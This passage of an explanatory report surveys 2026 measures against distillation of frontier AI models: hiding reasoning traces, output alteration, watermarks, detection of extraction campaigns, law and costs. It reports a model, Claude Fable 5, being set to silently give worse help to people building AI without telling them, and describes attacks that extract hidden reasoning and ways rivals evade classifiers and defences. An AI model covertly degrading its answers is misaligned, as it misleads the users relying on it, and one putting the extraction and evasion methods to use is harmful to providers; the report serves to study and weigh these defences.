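Unchanged progress would be harder to interpret. Moonshot might have found Chinese chips, obtained American ones through intermediaries, or learned to train more efficiently. It might also have relied more on distillation, which can cut the computing power a rival needs severalfold. A company that loses chips has more reason to collect other companies' outputs, so the rule could increase demand for disguised accounts. If Moonshot kept its pace while providers saw many more extraction attempts, distillation would look like a substitute for the lost chips. If those attempts fell instead, and its access to chips really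 had shrunk, its own research would be the more likely explanation.

Moonshot's next few releases won't settle the matter, because Moonshot may have done much of the training for them before the rule took effect. On its old schedule, Moonshot would release its next major model around January 2027. If the forecast is right and the rule cuts off Moonshot's access completely, it will release that model in July 2027 or later.

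## Tests of measures against distillation

American developers spent much of 2026 trying to make their models' outputs harder to collect or less useful for training. They have made the most measurable progress in protecting hidden reasoning traces. There is much less evidence that any defence protects the finished answers, grades and practice tasks that a rival can also take.

### Hiding the reasoning

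A provider that shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning withholds the text that teaches a student model most. Anthropic measured the effect by training students on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, a student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces completely would therefore have lowered a rival's score on this test by about 9 points. But in August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported recovering hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

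日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI strengthened its protection for GPT-6.2 Astra by training the model to refuse requests for its reasoning and adding classifiers that check requests and outputs, including the values the model sends to outside tools. The API also discards reasoning if a customer has changed an earlier part of the conversation.

OpenAI tested these defences by having six AI models try to extract reasoning. The models saw only what an outside customer sees, and they changed tactics based on the answers they got. The last two columns of the table estimate how many attempts a rival would need to collect 1,000 traces, the number Stanford used for s1, if every attempt had the reported chance of success.

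| What the attack targets | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts needed, GPT-6 Astra | Attempts needed, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1,900 | 500,000 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4,400 | 110,000 |

This is a large improvement, but a big campaign could still make half a million attempts. Anthropic counted an average of 640,000 exchanges a day in spring 2026 from accounts it linked to Alibaba. Detection is the greater obstacle, since every failure gives OpenAI another chance to notice. The average could also be misleading, because a rival only has to find one trick that works nearly every time, even if most never work.

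OpenAI's test did not include human attackers, who might find tricks that the six models missed. The company changed the model and its safeguards together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. It also didn't report how often the system blocked honest requests. The result is hard to judge without that rate, because a system that refused everything would score 0%. The test also doesn't cover a rival who settles for answers and summaries.

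Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence from real traffic that new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, and 日本時事新聞 adds that this applies to Anthropic's own infrastructure. The 90 to 99 percent figure therefore seems to exclude ordinary answers and copies of Claude that other cloud companies host. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to recognise.

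Whether the true cut is 90% or 99% matters a great deal. Moonshot's exchanges with Claude from May to July contained perhaps 216 billion to 575 billion tokens. If a 90% cut applied to all of them, 22 billion to 58 billion tokens would remain. That is three to nine times Epoch AI's estimate of the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99% cut would leave 2 billion to 6 billion, which is less than R1's set.

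A rival can also make up for missing reasoning traces with its own training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a comparison of defences, points out that someone who gets correct final answers without the reasoning could use them to train a student model to write its own. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason in a similar way, from problems with checkable answers.

### Altering the outputs

Other defences let customers read the reasoning but try to spoil it as training material. The best-known is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. The teacher model still writes one token at a time, but it chooses among the candidates by a modified score:

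score = ln p + λh

Here p is the teacher's usual probability for the token, h estimates how much the token would harm a student that learned from it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The defender doesn't know which student the rival will train, so it estimates h with a small stand-in model. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight by 2.7, which is enough for a token with a probability of 0.3 to overtake one with a probability of 0.6.

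Honest customers get the altered text too, so a stronger setting also worsens their answers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that ADS cuts a student model's accuracy on school-level word problems by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%.

That result assumes a rival who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues tested a slightly more careful rival. ADS often makes the teacher repeat itself, and deleting the repeated passages recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the three weakest of five ADS settings, doubling the number of queries and retrying wrong answers recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. At the stronger settings, honest customers would have to retry often to get a correct answer, and a rival who retried just as often also recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

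Some APIs let customers supply the first words of the model's answer, and this feature weakened the defence further. Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models.

Other researchers have tested defences against rivals who adapt. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) considers a student that concentrates on the most instructive examples, and Libon and colleagues report that defences were significantly less effective against it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It compares ADS with a method that deletes ten sentences from each trace, and lets the attacker pick one of four responses to each problem. Even with the best choice, the student's accuracy was only about 11% under ADS and 12% under the deletion method. But with ADS on, the teacher itself solved only 37% of the problems, so few customers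 would pay to use it.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) presents a newer method, which changes the style of the traces. Paraphrasing the traces with a program called DIPPER didn't restore the student's performance. But the researchers call this a legacy attack, and a serious rival would use a much stronger model to rewrite the traces.

Altering a model's outputs may do little to protect its skill as a grader from being copied. In *JudgeStealer* (2026), the defender retrained the teacher model's last layer to make its outputs less useful to students. For one small Qwen model, this lowered accuracy at judging answers by at most 0.7 percentage points.

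Altering outputs only for suspected distillers would spare most honest customers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly change these outputs to make distillation less effective. But the agencies also said that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A simpler check is to run every collected program and discard any that fails its tests, although a correct answer with unhelpful reasoning would pass.

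Libon and colleagues write that leaked source code for Claude Code showed Anthropic's API silently adding descriptions of invented tools to some sessions as a defense against distillation. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to use tools that don't exist.

### Hidden restrictions and honest customers

A provider that secretly alters answers will sometimes alter them for the wrong customer. Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026, when it disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at helping people develop frontier language models and that users wouldn't be told. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits covered help with building AI, and Anthropic kept its interventions against distillation visible, but the objection applies to any hidden alteration.

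*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) argues against hidden restrictions. Ready, who trains small models for a travel site, argues that ordinary software companies now do work once confined to AI laboratories. If Claude gives such a company bad advice, the company can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had applied.

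Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical limits avoided helping those most willing to break them. Willison was unconvinced and objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its developer doesn't like. Dent (2026) reported on June 11, in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, that Anthropic had reversed the policy within days. Three months later, the three agencies recommended subtle alterations. Their version depends on identifying distillers correctly, and a customer mistaken for one would be in Ready's position.

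### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark can't stop distillation, but it may help prove that it happened. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each position and makes the model slightly favour one half. In a text of 200 tokens, about 100 would come from the favoured half by chance. If 130 do, the excess is

(130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.2 standard deviations,

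which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's preference for certain tokens. Tom Sander and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Finding the same preference in a student would be better evidence of distillation than a shared mannerism like Kimi K3's "hmm let me reconsider", because nothing would lead an independently trained model to favour tokens chosen with someone else's key.

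In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues found that targeted paraphrasing of the training data removed the watermark that student models would otherwise have inherited. Even a surviving watermark wouldn't show who collected the text, so an accuser would still need account records.

### Finding the campaigns

Providers also try to identify distillers by how they use the service. Remler and Hayum sort the clues into four kinds. The table gives examples of each and ways a campaign can hide them.

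| Kind of clue | What may give a campaign away | How a campaign can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Many requests for reasoning, grading or data cleaning | Wording designed to pass the classifiers |
| Identity | Account details, payment methods, age of the account | Purchased accounts |
| Network | Location, or use of an anonymising service | Servers that also carry legitimate traffic |
| Behaviour | High volume, similar requests from many accounts, a quick switch to each new model | Mixing in ordinary customers' requests |

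Resellers can disguise the last three kinds of clue. The model's host still sees the prompts, but honest customers often send similar ones.

Companies have responded partly with stricter account checks. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often to set up false accounts. 许 reports that it has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a sharp rise over the summer. These numbers don't measure what share of distillers the companies catch, and the rise could come from better detection, more campaigns or both.

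Anthropic reports that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Because legitimate requests greatly outnumber attacks, most blocked requests could still be legitimate. Suppose 100 of every million requests try to extract reasoning and the classifiers catch them all. At a rate of 0.1%, they would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests, ten for every attack.

No single company sees all of a campaign that uses several hosts. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give developers one connection to many companies' models, can divide the traffic further. Remler and Hayum point out that the model's host may see only the routing service's credentials, while the service knows its customer but has no obligation to identify them. A distiller can also run free routing software on its own machines, and then no outside company has the record a routing service would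 hold.

Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how AI companies have started to share information. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a way to do this, but xAI was not a member in June, when Remler and Hayum recommended bringing in xAI and the American routing services.

They also found that legal doubts slow information sharing. Competitors may worry that it violates antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. Remler and Hayum want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins and similar data. The two agencies issued a statement in 2014 that largely settled the antitrust question for ordinary cyber threats.

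Remler and Hayum propose a shared database of prompt hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of each prompt. Two companies could discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the database would need a kind that tolerates small differences. Nobody has published a measurement of how much sharing reduces extraction.

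### Contracts, sanctions and export rules

OpenAI tightened its usage policies on November 20. 日本時事新聞 reports that the new policies prohibit using its models or their outputs to create training data, write tasks, grade answers or filter data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers people who do this for someone else. Any business that resells direct access now needs OpenAI's approval. These terms give the company clear grounds for closing an account, but they are much less useful for recovering damages from someone who opened the account under a false name on behalf of a company in China.

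On April 23, 2026, the White House concluded in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. It promised to share information with American companies and previewed steps to hold the distillers accountable.

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would go further by directing the government to identify, punish and deter distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on April 22. OpenAI was still expressing support for such legislation on November 20, so Congress had apparently not enacted the bill by then.

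Export controls leave a gap because the Commerce Department, as Remler and Hayum explain, doesn't treat answering API requests as a "controlled item". The department could put a reseller on the Entity List, its export blacklist. American companies would then have to screen for that reseller and might avoid it to protect their reputations, but the listing might not prohibit them from answering its requests. The November rule on overseas data centres doesn't obviously close this gap, because it concerns access to chips.

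The government can evidently restrict some hosted models, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but that directive covered only those two models and doesn't establish a general rule for API access.

To close the gap, Remler and Hayum want the president to declare a national emergency, which would allow the government to bar American companies from serving named foreign businesses. They would start with resellers and prohibit services to Chinese developers, then impose full financial sanctions on them if distillation continued. The threat might deter a company that wants foreign customers or investors. But other Chinese developers could still learn from open-weight models that the sanctioned companies already published.

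China's government has rejected the American accusations and defended distillation as a neutral technique, so it is unlikely to help American investigators find the people behind false accounts.

### Who bears the costs

Hiding a model's reasoning also hides it from people who want to check what the model is doing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when an AI agent works by itself. O'Shei admits that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Someone who can't see it may not step in until after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message.

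OpenAI still provides summaries and says it trains its models to answer ordinary requests for an explanation. That is probably enough for a customer who wants to follow an agent's progress, but it is less useful to an outside safety researcher looking for signs of deception, because a summary may omit the one sentence that reveals it. The companies can still read the full traces, so the main loss is independent checking. They could reduce that loss by giving vetted researchers access to full traces under contract, though they would then have to protect those accounts too.

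Measures against distillation also burden software developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting the results of earlier steps. With GPT-6.2, such changes can make the API discard reasoning, which the model must then redo. 日本時事新聞 reports that this can increase cost and delay and sometimes make answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change their software. Since September 24, it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, to make repeated attacks more expensive. Customers blocked by mistake also pay.

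The new terms may also affect lawful research and competition. Some of the best-documented American open models, including Olmo 3, were trained partly on OpenAI's outputs. A university lab that obeys the terms might have to give up useful data or ask a competitor for permission, while a company with thousands of false accounts ignores them. The Frontier Model Forum says defences should not impede legitimate research, but OpenAI and Anthropic also gain commercially from rules that make competing models harder to build.

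Protection also costs providers money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers, and that doing nothing would have been easier. It has urged other developers and hosts to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model, as Z.AI had already done when Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it.
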